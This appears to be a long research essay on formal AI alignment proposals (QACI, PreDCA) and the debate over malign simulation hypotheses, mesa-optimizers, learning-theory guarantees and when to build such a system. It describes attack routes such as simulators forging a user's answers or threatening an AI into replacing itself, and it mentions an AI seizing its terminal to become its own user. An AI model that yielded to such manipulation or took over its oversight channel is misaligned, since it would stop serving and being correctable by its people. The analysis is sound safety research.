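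One critic wrote that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one based on COSI or a later version of it, but only once the theory is much more developed. Before then, she wants to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, compare them with findings from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models.

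Her remaining condition is that it is no longer feasible to wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL, but without one she won't promise to wait for an academic consensus that she believes will never come. This condition could be met before the theory is ready, and CORAL would then have to choose between launching an unvalidated protocol and not launching at all.

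## Hypotheses that would make the AI serve the wrong person

QACI and PreDCA both consider a vast range of possible universes and give the simpler ones more weight. In each universe, QACI looks for Cindy's file and PreDCA looks for the user. Some of those universes may contain intelligent agents who simulate the AI and everything it sees. A malign simulation hypothesis says that the AI lives in such a simulation and that the agent running it wants to steer the AI's behaviour. That agent could write its own answer where QACI's formula looks for Cindy's, or take Alice's place as the apparent user in PreDCA.

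Yudkowsky described the general danger in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016). If an AI's goal refers to whatever causes its sense data, such as the programmers who press its keys, a distant superintelligence can try to hack that reference by simulating many similar AIs, so that the real one couldn't tell whether it was simulated. This would put the designers in a security contest with a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky advised them to avoid such a contest if at all possible.

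### How a simple universe could gain influence

Christiano made the argument in detail in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, a simplicity prior over all programs that print a string of data. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands it and adds rough figures. Suppose an AI uses this prior to predict what its camera will record. The argument has seven steps:

1. The prior weights programs by length and ignores running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years has a high weight.
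2. Some very simple universes contain intelligent life. Xu guesses that the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading out one cell might take about 16 bytes to describe, and that 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range.
3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that the prior includes programs that simulate their universe and print data from some part of it.
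4. Some of them want influence over other universes. They simulate civilizations that use the prior for important decisions, including ours, and work out what the AI's camera will record.
5. They write this record into a part of their universe that a short program would read.
6. That program now predicts the camera as well as the true account does. The true account needs a bridge rule for one particular camera, so it may be longer.
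7. When a decision matters enough, the inhabitants change the record, and the AI acts on a false prediction.

In her AXRP interview, Kosoy said that the simulators might save a hundred bits this way. Their hypothesis would then have 2^100 times as much weight as the truth, and the AI would be practically certain that it was in a simulation. A false prediction would eventually refute the hypothesis, but perhaps too late. For example, the simulators could threaten a catastrophe unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed, and an AI that obeyed would never find out that the threat was empty.

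Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the change into the program. The program describes some simple physics, and the inhabitants of the world it simulates decide for themselves when to lie.

### Which premises are in dispute

The fifth step is the most contested. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe the program reads. He pictures the universe as a computation on a machine's work tapes, and its results go to a separate output tape that has no effect on anything the inhabitants can observe. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, and no amount of intelligence would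 help the inhabitants choose between them.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know. Only a tiny fraction of output rules read one particular camera on Earth, so the true account depends on an unlikely rule too. The inhabitants can write their record in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter, in particles of unprecedented energy, or in front of a quadrillion cameras. They only have to match more of the probable rules than that one camera does. This is a good reply to the claim that their ignorance makes them powerless, but nobody has calculated how the fraction of rules they could match compares with the fraction that read the camera.

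Cohen also doubted that reasonable agents would bother. Christiano had suggested that a civilization might make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would add a penalty of less than 7 bits to its hypothesis. Cohen answered that sensible agents don't decide at random whether to take on a project, and that if each step of the story needs a few extra bits to make the agents behave as required, their intelligence explains little of what they do.

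The simulators may gain some bits by concentrating on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that they could consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions, which would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Cohen thought a simple program could restrict itself to the same cases without containing any agents, so there would be no risk of betrayal.

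*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the simulators would have enough computing power to predict how somebody will use the prior, which other critics had not challenged. The simulators live inside one of the programs that the prior covers, so they would need a way to understand the whole prior that takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because almost every problem has some algorithms that are far more efficient than others.

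Rival simulators might cancel one another out, since they want different things. Xu replies that the simplest universe may have most of the influence. Alternatively, a hundred equally influential civilizations could each make the attempt with 1% probability, so that each gets a hundredth of the resources on average.

Other critics accept much of the reasoning but question whether it describes an attack. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) begins with his earlier view that the universal prior is a proper way to reason, so if it gives serious weight to a simulation, we should too, and nobody has tricked the AI. He has since changed his mind somewhat. One commenter on the post suggested that the problem may be one of decision theory, since an AI could believe that it might be in a simulation and still refuse to do what the simulators want.

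David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) argues that the universal prior isn't essential to the danger and that a more general argument works without it. If he is right, designers can't remove the danger just by choosing a different prior.

### Forged answers in QACI

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses a case similar to Cindy's week, in which people use the universal prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. When the year ends, the real answer arrives and shows that a forged prediction was wrong. In QACI the week is counterfactual, so no real answer arrives and later evidence can't expose a forgery.

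The forgers can influence the AI without deceiving it. Score averages over all hypotheses according to their weight, so the AI would have to count the forged answers even if it knew exactly which ones they were. The averaging also limits the forgers' power. If they have 10% of the weight and Cindy has 90%, they can't make the AI prefer an output that Cindy's function scores more than about 0.11 below her favourite. But they can choose freely among the outputs within that margin, which might include a nearly perfect program with one clause in their favour.

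QACI relies on the programs *f* and *g*, rather than a bridge rule for a camera, to find the file. A forger can write a copy in a format that shorter programs can read, so Leake and Persson built several defences into the definition to keep such copies from outweighing the original.

The two observation strings identify the AI's place in the universe. They would probably include a full explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a language model. The designers produce one string before the question file and the other between the question file and the AI's launch, and the formula checks that the second string comes after the question. A universe without this material gets hardly any weight, which excludes anyone who knows nothing about Earth. A civilization that simulates Earth accurately could still qualify, as could an AI that takes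 over Earth later and finds the files.

Another defence is to prefer the closest matching world-state. If the same pair of programs would find Cindy's file on Monday and an attacker's copy a century later, Loc counts only the earlier one. Leake and Persson introduced this rule to stop attackers from capturing the location with copies they generate. But Loc applies it separately to each pair. If the attacker uses a new format, the pair that reads it may find no earlier copy, in which case the attacker's copy counts. It still loses some mass for being late. Other things being equal, a copy that appears ten times as many steps after the first observation string has about a hundredth of the mass, but programs four bits shorter would more than make up for this.

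Judging by the definition of Loc, the signature protects the answers, though one reader of the formalization couldn't see any purpose in it. Unlike the random question file, an answer may be very short, such as "give every output a score of 1" followed by zeros. Without signatures, *f* could read a blank disk, flip the few bits that spell out this answer, and so find an answer that nobody wrote.

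To prevent this, Cindy's computer has to hash her answer and the question together and put the hash in front of the answer. The hash adds about two billion bits that look random. *f* would have to be much longer to contain them, and it isn't supposed to have time to compute them.

Unlike an ordinary digital signature, however, the calculation requires no private key or other secret, so anybody who knows the question and has enough computing power can sign whatever they like. The signature stops *f* from inventing answers, but it doesn't stop a simulating civilization, or an unaligned AI that somebody launches during a counterfactual week.

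The penalties for running time reduce the mass of hypotheses that rely on long simulations. Loc penalizes slow *f* and *g*, so they can't simulate a civilization themselves without a large loss of mass. If the simulators live in the universe under consideration, their work doesn't slow *f* and *g*, but it does delay the forged strings' appearance. Suppose their universe needs a million steps to simulate one step of ours (an invented figure). Mass falls with the square of the number of steps, so this reduces the mass of the first observation string by a factor of 10^12. Under the suggested weighting of universes, a starting tape 20 digits shorter would cancel the loss. The searches for the other strings add further penalties, so the simulators' universe would have to be simpler still. It is unknown whether any such universe exists.

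Leake and Persson didn't claim that these defences were enough. They considered locating the AI's output or its running code as well, to tie the formula more closely to the real AI, but weren't convinced that this would help with the failures they feared, such as a hijacked simulation. They wondered whether a goal that scored worlds instead of actions would lead the AI to ignore such simulations, because it couldn't steer much of the future from inside one. They didn't know how to arrange this, or whether it would help. They also hoped to find a formal check that neither the AI nor *f* and *g* were computing the hash, since the existing definition only assumes that they can't.

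### Filtering out hostile hypotheses in PreDCA

PreDCA's use of infra-Bayesian physicalism removes one of the simulators' advantages. The AI looks for its own program in the universe, so the true account doesn't need a long bridge rule for a camera. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism for themselves, if they had a computer that could run short versions of their own source code. AIXI couldn't, because its source code is infinitely long.

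A simulation might still have a high weight for other reasons, which is why the 2022 protocol filters out hypotheses with malign precursors.

Kosoy thought this could also solve inner alignment. Her AI learns hypotheses about the world and then computes a policy from them. She suspected that the second step can't produce a mesa-optimizer, a part of the system that pursues its own goal, because it involves no learning. Any mesa-optimizer would therefore have to be inside a hypothesis. A plausible physicalist hypothesis that contained one would look like a malign simulation, and the filter would remove it. She acknowledged that modern deep reinforcement learning doesn't separate the two steps so clearly. If a system learns how valuable each action is, she would treat those learned values as part of the hypothesis.

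The filter depends on its classifier, and Soto pointed out that simulators could make themselves resemble humans closely enough to pass a rough test based on neuroscience. He also worried that the AI has to search an enormous number of hypotheses to find the true one, perhaps as many as there are possible programs for the AI itself. Removing every dangerous hypothesis might then be as hard as the original problem of finding a safe program.

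### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might be safe without this filter. Her idea builds on Robert Aumann's theorem that if two rational people start with the same prior and each one's current probability for something is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. The theorem doesn't cover cartesian agents in the same room, because each has a prior written from its own point of view. A cartesian AI may conclude that it is in a simulation when Alice, who sees the same evidence from her own position, has no reason to.

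Kosoy conjectured that two physicalist agents would reach compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their viewpoints, under these conditions:

- They share the same physical universe.
- They have a close causal relationship, in which each can see what the other sees.
- Neither occupies a privileged location in the universe.
- They start with similar or compatible priors.
- They have similar utility functions, though she wasn't sure that this was necessary.

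Suppose the AI suspects that it is in a simulation detailed enough to fool it indefinitely. The AI talks to Alice and watches her, so the simulation must contain a detailed Alice too. The real Alice should take the possibility as seriously as the AI does. If the AI's beliefs always converge with hers, every hypothesis it ends up with has Alice at the keyboard, and it will serve her even if they both live in a simulation.

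The conjecture concerns what Alice ought to believe, but few people have a view about how to weight all possible universes. To apply it to her, Kosoy has to show that a real person is close enough to a physicalist agent with a compatible prior. Assuming this is substantial, though it may be reasonable if Alice's policy includes what she would conclude after long reflection.

The last condition risks circularity. The AI is supposed to adopt Alice's utility function once it has identified her correctly. If the theorem applies only to agents with similar utility functions, it has to assume that the AI adopts her goals in order to prove that it will. Kosoy saw that this might make the argument a useless tautology.

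She hoped for a solution like the one that works for FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, their reasoning seems circular, but Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that both find the proof and cooperate. She offered this only as a vague analogy. If the theorem turns out not to need the last condition, the problem disappears.

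### Could a simulator pass for the user?

Soto accepted that the newer approach needed less filtering, but he looked for ways a simulator could get around it. The simulator could make microscopic changes to the simulated world in response to the AI's behaviour. It could also slow the simulation down and read the AI's output before the simulated Alice saw it. Its causal loop with the AI would then be shorter than hers, so the AI might choose the simulator as its user.

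Kosoy replied that the AI would count every agent whose loop is below a fixed threshold as a user, rather than just choosing the agent with the shortest loop. If a simulator's loop were below the threshold along with Alice's, there would be two users, so the AI would discard the simulator's hypothesis. She agreed that this was still a kind of filtering, though simpler than before.

Soto then asked whether the simulator could push Alice above the threshold and so become the only user. Kosoy said no, because a simulation has to match everything the AI sees, including how Alice and the AI respond to each other. If the real Alice answers within two seconds, a simulation in which she takes an hour makes false predictions, and the AI soon rejects it.

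Soto suggested that the simulator could instead make tiny changes where the AI wasn't yet certain about reality, such as in parts of Alice's brain, so that information took longer to pass through her. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave her below the threshold. With a threshold of 10 seconds, for example, it makes no difference whether she takes 2 seconds or 2.01. He conceded the point.

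Kosoy then raised a more serious possibility herself. The simulation might contain only a coarse version of Alice, detailed enough to produce her typing and her camera image but too crude for the AI to recognize as an agent. The simulator could then be the only user below the threshold, and the AI would serve it. Kosoy's reply about the electric shocks makes this worrying, because a coarse simulation may leave out most of the computations the bridge transform uses to find a person.

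She proposed two possible answers. The designers could define coarse-grained agents and allow them to be users. Or any simulation good enough to imitate Alice might have to contain an actual agent with similar goals, in which case nothing needs fixing. The second answer becomes more plausible the longer and more varied Alice's conversation with the AI is, but the AI might have to act before the conversation is long enough. Kosoy said that settling the question would probably require developing more of the mathematics, and it was still open when the exchange ended.

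More generally, Soto thought humans could not design a procedure that would exclude every attack, because there were so many possible attacks and the space of hypotheses was so vast. Kosoy returned to her comparison with cryptography. If certain widely believed conjectures about computation are true, some cryptographic protocols are immune to every attack within their model, however many there are. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of this kind.

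Soto agreed that having many kinds of attack doesn't make defence impossible. But the comparison with cryptography shows only that such a theorem could exist. Cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker is trying to do and, in most protocols, how much computing power the attacker has. Kosoy still needs exact definitions of the user and of a coarse-grained agent, and a civilization in a simple universe may have far more computing power than anyone on Earth.

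### Optimizers in the learning procedure

Soto's last objection was to Kosoy's claim about inner alignment, that a mesa-optimizer must be inside a hypothesis. Soto accepted this for an AI that checks every hypothesis by brute force, because that search is too simple to contain one. But a practical AI would need shortcuts for finding good hypotheses, and a mesa-optimizer could develop in those shortcuts. It might then favour hypotheses that get Alice slightly wrong in a way that suits its own goal. The agreement theorem might not prevent this, since the AI's model of Alice will always contain some errors.

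Kosoy replied that her AI would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least conjectured, to find the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than such open-ended heuristics. Such results already exist for simpler methods, including some reinforcement learning algorithms in small environments. She also hoped that the agreement theorem would exclude every undesirable hypothesis, not just make attacks harder, though she left its exact assumptions to future work.

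A program might also attack the AI's own computer. Kosoy suggested giving the AI prior beliefs about this danger, for example that the vast majority of programs won't hack the machine that runs them. The AI would need to be cautious enough to avoid dangerous programs, but not so cautious about side effects that it never ran anything. She expected this balance to be easier to find on a more secure computer.

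Soto said he had misunderstood the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol. He had thought of PreDCA as an outer layer that designers could fit around any superintelligence, leaving inner alignment for others to solve. Kosoy's answer resolves his objection, but it makes the claim about inner alignment depend on an algorithm that doesn't yet exist. She believed that deep learning has theoretical guarantees nobody has worked out. Researchers would have to discover them and change the method until it provides the guarantees PreDCA needs, or invent a different algorithm. She was cautiously optimistic, partly because an algorithm is easier to look for when researchers know exactly which mathematical property it must have.

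## What was proved, built and published

Kosoy hopes for a protocol with a proof of safety, and Leake wanted a formula good enough to launch. Public work on the two projects by late 2026 falls under four heads:

| | QACI | PreDCA and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A nearly complete formula, with some parts left to choose | Exact for finding programs, partial for finding the user |
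| Theorems about parts | None known | Several, on the bridge transform and on learning |
| Theorem about the whole protocol | None known | None yet |
| Running code | None known | None known |

Some of these gaps are certain. No program can calculate QACI's Score exactly, because Score is uncomputable. Nobody can have proved that PreDCA serves its user, because the proof would need a learning algorithm and a finished definition of the user, and neither exists. The entries marked "none known" are less certain, because somebody may have done the work without publishing it.

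### QACI after 2023

Leake and Persson's 2023 formalization seems to be the latest full version of QACI. People went on arguing about it, for example in *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), but no theorem, revised formula or toy program appears to have followed.

A toy program wouldn't be hard to write. The four-bit universe with a lamp and a file is small enough to work through by hand, and a ten-bit universe has only 1,024 possible states. Somebody could add a backup copy of the file, write a few dozen candidate pairs of *f* and *g*, and see whether Loc gives more mass to the original or the backup. The result would depend on the programming language and wouldn't show what would happen in our universe, but it could expose mistakes like the one in the formula for *F*.

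Secrecy might explain part of the silence. When Orthogonal announced itself, it promised to be careful with information that could speed up dangerous AI if it spread, and called unlisted posts a reasonable default for sharing its work with outsiders. Leake later said that if someone tells her about a danger she would have discovered herself a week later, they can ask her to keep quiet for only a week. Orthogonal's caution gives it a reason to hide a method for making AI pursue a goal, but much less reason to hide a theorem about finding a file, which would hardly help anyone build an AI.

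It is unclear whether Orthogonal was still active in 2026, or what its staff were doing. Leake's undated Alignment Forum profile lists her as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research.

Leake also expected the people in the counterfactual weeks to do some of the proving. QACI lets Cindy invoke calculations far too large for any real computer, some of which could be dangerous. Nothing in the formula prevents this, so Leake said that the user has to be careful about which calculations to invoke. Cindy could avoid the very large ones, or wait until her successors had proved them safe. Some of the safety proofs would then exist only as part of an answer the AI has to guess.

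### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is closer to a program. Ku wrote its goal function in setlX, a programming language based on the notation of set theory, so a computer can at least check that the definitions fit together. It isn't clear whether anyone has run the function on an example, even a tiny invented brain. Nobody could run it on a real brain, because it needs unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world.

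### Proofs about finding programs

Kosoy and Appel proved basic facts about the bridge transform when they introduced infra-Bayesian physicalism. Three of these facts have simple meanings:

- **A closer look never makes a running program disappear.** Suppose a lamp is always on, but glows red if a program outputs 1 and green if it outputs 0. If a description of the universe records only whether the lamp is on, the program's minimum probability of running is 0. If it also records the colour, the minimum is 1. Adding detail can raise the minimum but can't lower it.
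- **Ruling out possibilities never lowers the minimum either.** Ogren's 2025 revision gives up this property so that an AI can prefer that a program not run.
- **Averaging hypotheses can hide a running program but can't invent one.** Hence the rule of applying the transform to each hypothesis first.

The proofs are short. The first fact holds because the transform's check replaces program outputs and deletes some cases, but doesn't change the physical states. Blurring the description of those states before the check therefore gives the same result as blurring it afterwards, so every distribution that passes the check under the detailed description still passes once it is blurred. The blurred description may allow further distributions, which can only lower the minimum.

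These results support the step in which PreDCA works out which programs the universe runs. They show that the transform behaves sensibly when a description changes, but not that Alice's program would pass the test in a realistic description of her office. The later steps have less support. Kosoy's conjecture that behaviour determines a utility function was false as she first stated it, and nobody has proved her conjecture that the AI's beliefs will agree with Alice's.

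### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

An AI has to learn which of its hypotheses are true before it can find Alice in them. Two papers from 2025 are about how well it can learn this when each hypothesis describes only part of the world.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every action. In every round, an adversary can pick any distribution in the set, based on everything that has happened so far. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how its arm moves and how objects respond, but not what the people in the house will do, especially if they react to what the robot did yesterday.

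Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best reward it could have guaranteed. Suppose Fred plays two slot machines for 1,000 rounds. The true hypothesis is that machine A pays at least 0.7 per round on average and machine B at least 0.5, so the best guarantee is 700. If he collects 640, his regret is 60. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, regret per round approaches zero, which means Fred has learned to do at least about as well as the guarantee.

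The agent's predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis for long, because its bettor would keep winning and eventually own more than all the money in the market.

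The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose machine A pays 0.8 but the market keeps predicting 0.9. Both figures are consistent with the hypothesis that A pays "at least 0.7", so the bettor for that hypothesis has no reason to bet against the prediction. The pessimist profits by betting against it, and those bets correct the error.

With a million hypotheses, the market's total error stays below about 19 with a probability of 99%, however many rounds there are. (The largest possible error in one round is 1.) The regret then obeys

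regret ≤ 2*TD* + *α* + 2*Tδ*

where *T* is the number of rounds, *α* limits how much the predictions overestimate rewards, and *δ* is the probability that the limits on the market's errors fail. *D* measures how hard the problem is. Roughly, it is how much the agent can lose while facing hypotheses that its observations hardly distinguish from its current beliefs. It gets smaller as the allowed prediction error per round shrinks.

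Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on regret. If *D* shrinks more slowly than every power of the allowed error, no algorithm can keep regret below *T*^*a* for any exponent *a* less than 1. If *D* shrinks fast enough and good predictions are possible, their algorithm succeeds. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly. For example, if *D* shrinks like the square root of the error, the upper bound grows roughly as *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound as *T*^(1/2).

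They applied the theory to two kinds of problem that others had studied. In robust linear bandits, where a list of numbers specifies each hypothesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of the length. With 20 numbers, the new bound is about 20 times smaller.

The second kind is a small world with *S* states and *A* possible actions, in which the agent acts for *T* episodes of *H* steps each. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most *H*√(*S*³*AT*), whereas the best previous bound grew as *T*^(2/3). The new bound is therefore better over a very long run. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, however, it exceeds all the reward the agent could possibly miss until about 400,000 episodes have passed. When both bounds use the same scale of rewards, the new one falls below the old one only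 after *S*⁷*A*, or about 40 million, episodes.

The algorithm isn't computationally efficient either. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows only as √*T*.

This work supports PreDCA's assumption that an AI can learn from hypotheses that leave much of the world undescribed, but it is still far from a guarantee for the protocol. The agent studied knows its reward function from the start, while PreDCA's AI has to infer one from Alice. Its hypotheses are about its own actions and observations, like a cartesian agent's, and the work doesn't use the bridge transform. There is still no learning theory for physicalist agents.

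The agent can also recover from its mistakes, because every round offers the same choices again. An AI that serves the wrong person may have no chance to correct the mistake.

### Predictions that leave room

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a simpler problem in which the learner only makes predictions. The learner may predict several possibilities, and the true hypothesis may also allow several. In one of her examples, a program must predict the next symbol in a Python file. After "2=" the only legal symbol is another "=", but after "2==" many symbols are legal, including "3" and "x" but not "#".

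A prediction is correct if it includes the symbol that comes next and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. If a learner predicts only "3" and the next symbol is "x", it was overconfident. If it predicts "3, x or #" and the true hypothesis forbids any of these, it was underconfident, even if the next symbol is "3". The second requirement stops the learner from succeeding by predicting that anything might happen.

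Kosoy proved that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups. Over *N* predictions, the best possible learner makes a number of mistakes that

- stays below a fixed limit,
- grows roughly as √*N*, or
- grows in proportion to *N*.

The first two descriptions imply few mistakes. Over a million predictions, √*N* is about a thousand, or one mistake per thousand predictions, though the exact rate may include logarithmic factors. In the last group, the learner may keep making mistakes at a substantial rate forever.

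Underconfidence makes learning harder because the learner may never find out about it. Suppose one of 1,000 lamps is always on, and each of the others may be on or off whenever somebody looks. A learner that predicts "on or off" for the special lamp is wrong every time, but it only ever sees the lamp on, which its prediction allowed. If it tests a lamp by predicting "on", it will be wrong whenever an ordinary lamp is off. By Kosoy's result, an adversary can force 999 mistakes. In ordinary online learning with 1,000 hypotheses, the best learner makes at most about 10, because it can choose its predictions so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

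A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not have identified the true hypothesis. If the adversary never shows a particular legal symbol, the learner cannot discover that the symbol is legal.

For PreDCA, the result clarifies when an AI can learn a partial description of the world, such as the laws that limit a car's motion, without modeling the driver. But the setting has no actions, utilities or probabilities, and it assumes that one of the AI's hypotheses is true, though that hypothesis can leave much about the world unspecified.

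### The hot stove

In 2023, before these papers appeared, David Matolcsi examined the theory's guarantees in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak", but thought it plausible that the theory brought researchers closer to better ones.

He began with a fault in ordinary learning theory. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the second always gives less reward. Under all of the agent's hypotheses, the lights it sees are independent random events. A foolish policy could press the worse button for as long as the lights alternate between red and green, and never press it again after the pattern breaks. Under the agent's hypotheses, the chance that the pattern lasts for 20 lights is at most about one in a million, so the policy has low regret under all of them and counts as having learned. But if the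 lights always alternate, an agent following this policy will press the worse button forever.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which Matolcsi calls laws, prevent some of these failures. He considers a sequence in which a bad light appears at every position whose number isn't divisible by a square larger than 1, and a good light appears everywhere else. No simple machine produces this sequence, but a simple law covers a large part of it. Under this law, every fourth and every ninth light is good, and an adversary controls the rest.

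Under that law, the adversary could show bad lights about 66.7% of the time. If it produces Matolcsi's exact sequence instead, it shows them about 60.8% of the time. It would accept that loss of six percentage points if the sequence tricked the agent into a mistake that loses the agent more than that every round. An agent with low regret under the law therefore can't have that weakness. The agent's law only has to describe the sequence well enough, not completely.

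The weakness returns if good things happen that no law explains. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent plans for the worst case that its laws allow, as if an evil deity controlled everything else. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. The deity wouldn't have allowed this much good luck to trick the agent into touching the stove, so none of the agent's laws prepared it for this, and the guarantee no longer stops it from touching the stove.

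The reason is that regret is measured against the reward that the agent's best true law guarantees. If that law guarantees 0.7 a day and good weather adds 0.2, the agent can lose the whole 0.2 by burning its hands and still have no regret. Appel and Kosoy's bounds use the same kind of regret, so they don't rule this out either.

One proposed solution is a law that also limits how bad everything else can be on average. Matolcsi objects that the law has to specify a period for the average. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the law in time to benefit from it.

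A commenter, apparently Kosoy, argued that an agent might touch the stove to find out whether doing so is sometimes useful. The commenter added that early chemists might have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. It had burned its hand many times, and he found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel what it had learned.

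The commenter then accepted that the regret bound by itself doesn't rule out touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. The first idea for a stronger requirement that would keep the agent away was that the agent should converge to the policy that is best under the true hypothesis, even if the world is slightly noisy. But the commenter soon noticed that two hypotheses can both be true if one is a more detailed version of the other, and there may be no policy that is best under both. The tentative conclusion was that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because with a rich enough set of hypotheses it can never be sure that touching it has no hidden benefit.

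This is a reasonable defence of exploration, but it leaves a problem for PreDCA. Alice would want to know which mistakes her AI might still make after it has learned, but a regret bound limits only the total loss from those mistakes, relative to a pessimistic standard.

Matolcsi also discusses traps, which are actions with permanent consequences. Suppose one of two buttons leads to endless happiness and the other to endless misery, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No policy can do well under both possibilities. Neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory had a good account of what to do in such cases, so the theorems exclude them. The real world is full of traps, including death, and a superintelligence could create many more.

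### An experiment with agents on a grid

The closest thing to a working test of PreDCA's tasks comes from outside Kosoy's group. In *Artificial Empathy* (August 2026), Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan trained a system to detect an agent from observations alone and to reconstruct its policy. They didn't implement PreDCA or cite Kosoy's work.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that any physical event, even an apple falling off a table, could in principle be an agent's action. PreDCA would deal with this by measuring how well a program achieves a simple goal. They instead start with an AI that is itself an agent, and test whether it can predict events by assuming that something similar to itself is acting.

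The experiment takes place on a grid of 15 by 15 squares and has three stages:

1. They train one agent to collect three pieces of food, each worth 1 point, and another to reach the lower-left edge, also worth 1 point. Every step costs 0.01 points. Each agent learns a model of its world and a value for each action.
2. A new system starts with a copy of the food agent's networks and watches the edge agent move around. A decoy that moves at random is on the same grid. Nobody tells the system which of the two is the agent, what actions it takes or what reward it gets. The system adjusts its networks to predict the next state of the grid, with a penalty for changing them too much and another for being undecided about which action the agent will take.
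3. The system plays the edge game itself, using the values it has inferred. If it has learned from the decoy, it should do badly.

Over five runs, the system did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and nearly as well as the edge agent. Kuhn and colleagues present the scores as curves rather than exact figures.

The result shows that a small system can sometimes learn what an agent is doing without labelled actions or rewards, even with a distraction nearby. It is less clear how much the food agent's networks helped, because the paper compares the system with a random walk and with the agent it watched, but not with a system that starts from random networks. The starting agent also had the same structure as the one it had to imitate, and the paper doesn't test how performance changes when the two are less alike.

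Several features of PreDCA's task are missing. The grid is fully visible and contains only one real agent, so the system never has to choose between Alice, Bob and the cat. The system succeeds by imitating the agent, which wouldn't distinguish what Alice wants from her mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues plan to add more agents and hide parts of the grid. They also hope to build a system that combines its own policy with those of the agents around it, which is closer to PreDCA's purpose.

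No similar experiment with ADAM appears to exist. Kosoy's measure involves the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general, but researchers could approximate it on a grid this small. They could then test whether the measure identifies the edge agent rather than the decoy, and whether it recovers the goal of reaching the edge.

### When would Kosoy build it?

The lack of tests matters because Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence on these ideas. The critic who feared that she and Appel might do so too soon raised the concern in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 post with a broader argument.

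The post's objection applies to every attempt to write down the relationship between an AI and its user. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a particular person. A shortcut such as "whoever has access to this terminal" can fail because the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's protocol prevents this by looking for a user who was there before the AI could affect anything. The critic's more general worry was that even if a clean definition exists, it would be hard to know that somebody had found it, since an unexpected philosophical confusion could invalidate the reasoning.

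The critic doesn't think that learning easily solves the problem. An AI may have to be highly competent before it can learn what a person wants, and by then it may be able to interfere with attempts to correct it. This gives some support to Kosoy's approach, because a correct definition would be in place before the AI became competent, but it also makes a mistake in the definition more dangerous.

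Kosoy answered for herself and for CORAL, adding that Appel might have his own view. Her conditions for building were a much more developed theory, well-tested assumptions and no time left to wait for stronger evidence. The theoretical tests include working out in detail what the assumptions imply and whether those implications are coherent and convincing. She also invited thoughtful criticism from other researchers.

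By late 2026 the first two conditions were far from met. The proofs about learning don't yet cover physicalist agents, and CORAL doesn't appear to have published a scaled-down model. Such a model would be the best answer to the critic, because people who can't follow the mathematics could still see whom it served. Kosoy wants to study these models with interpretability tools derived from the same theory. If the theory's account of agents were wrong, those tools might be wrong in the same way, so researchers would also need to check the models with tools that don't depend on the theory.
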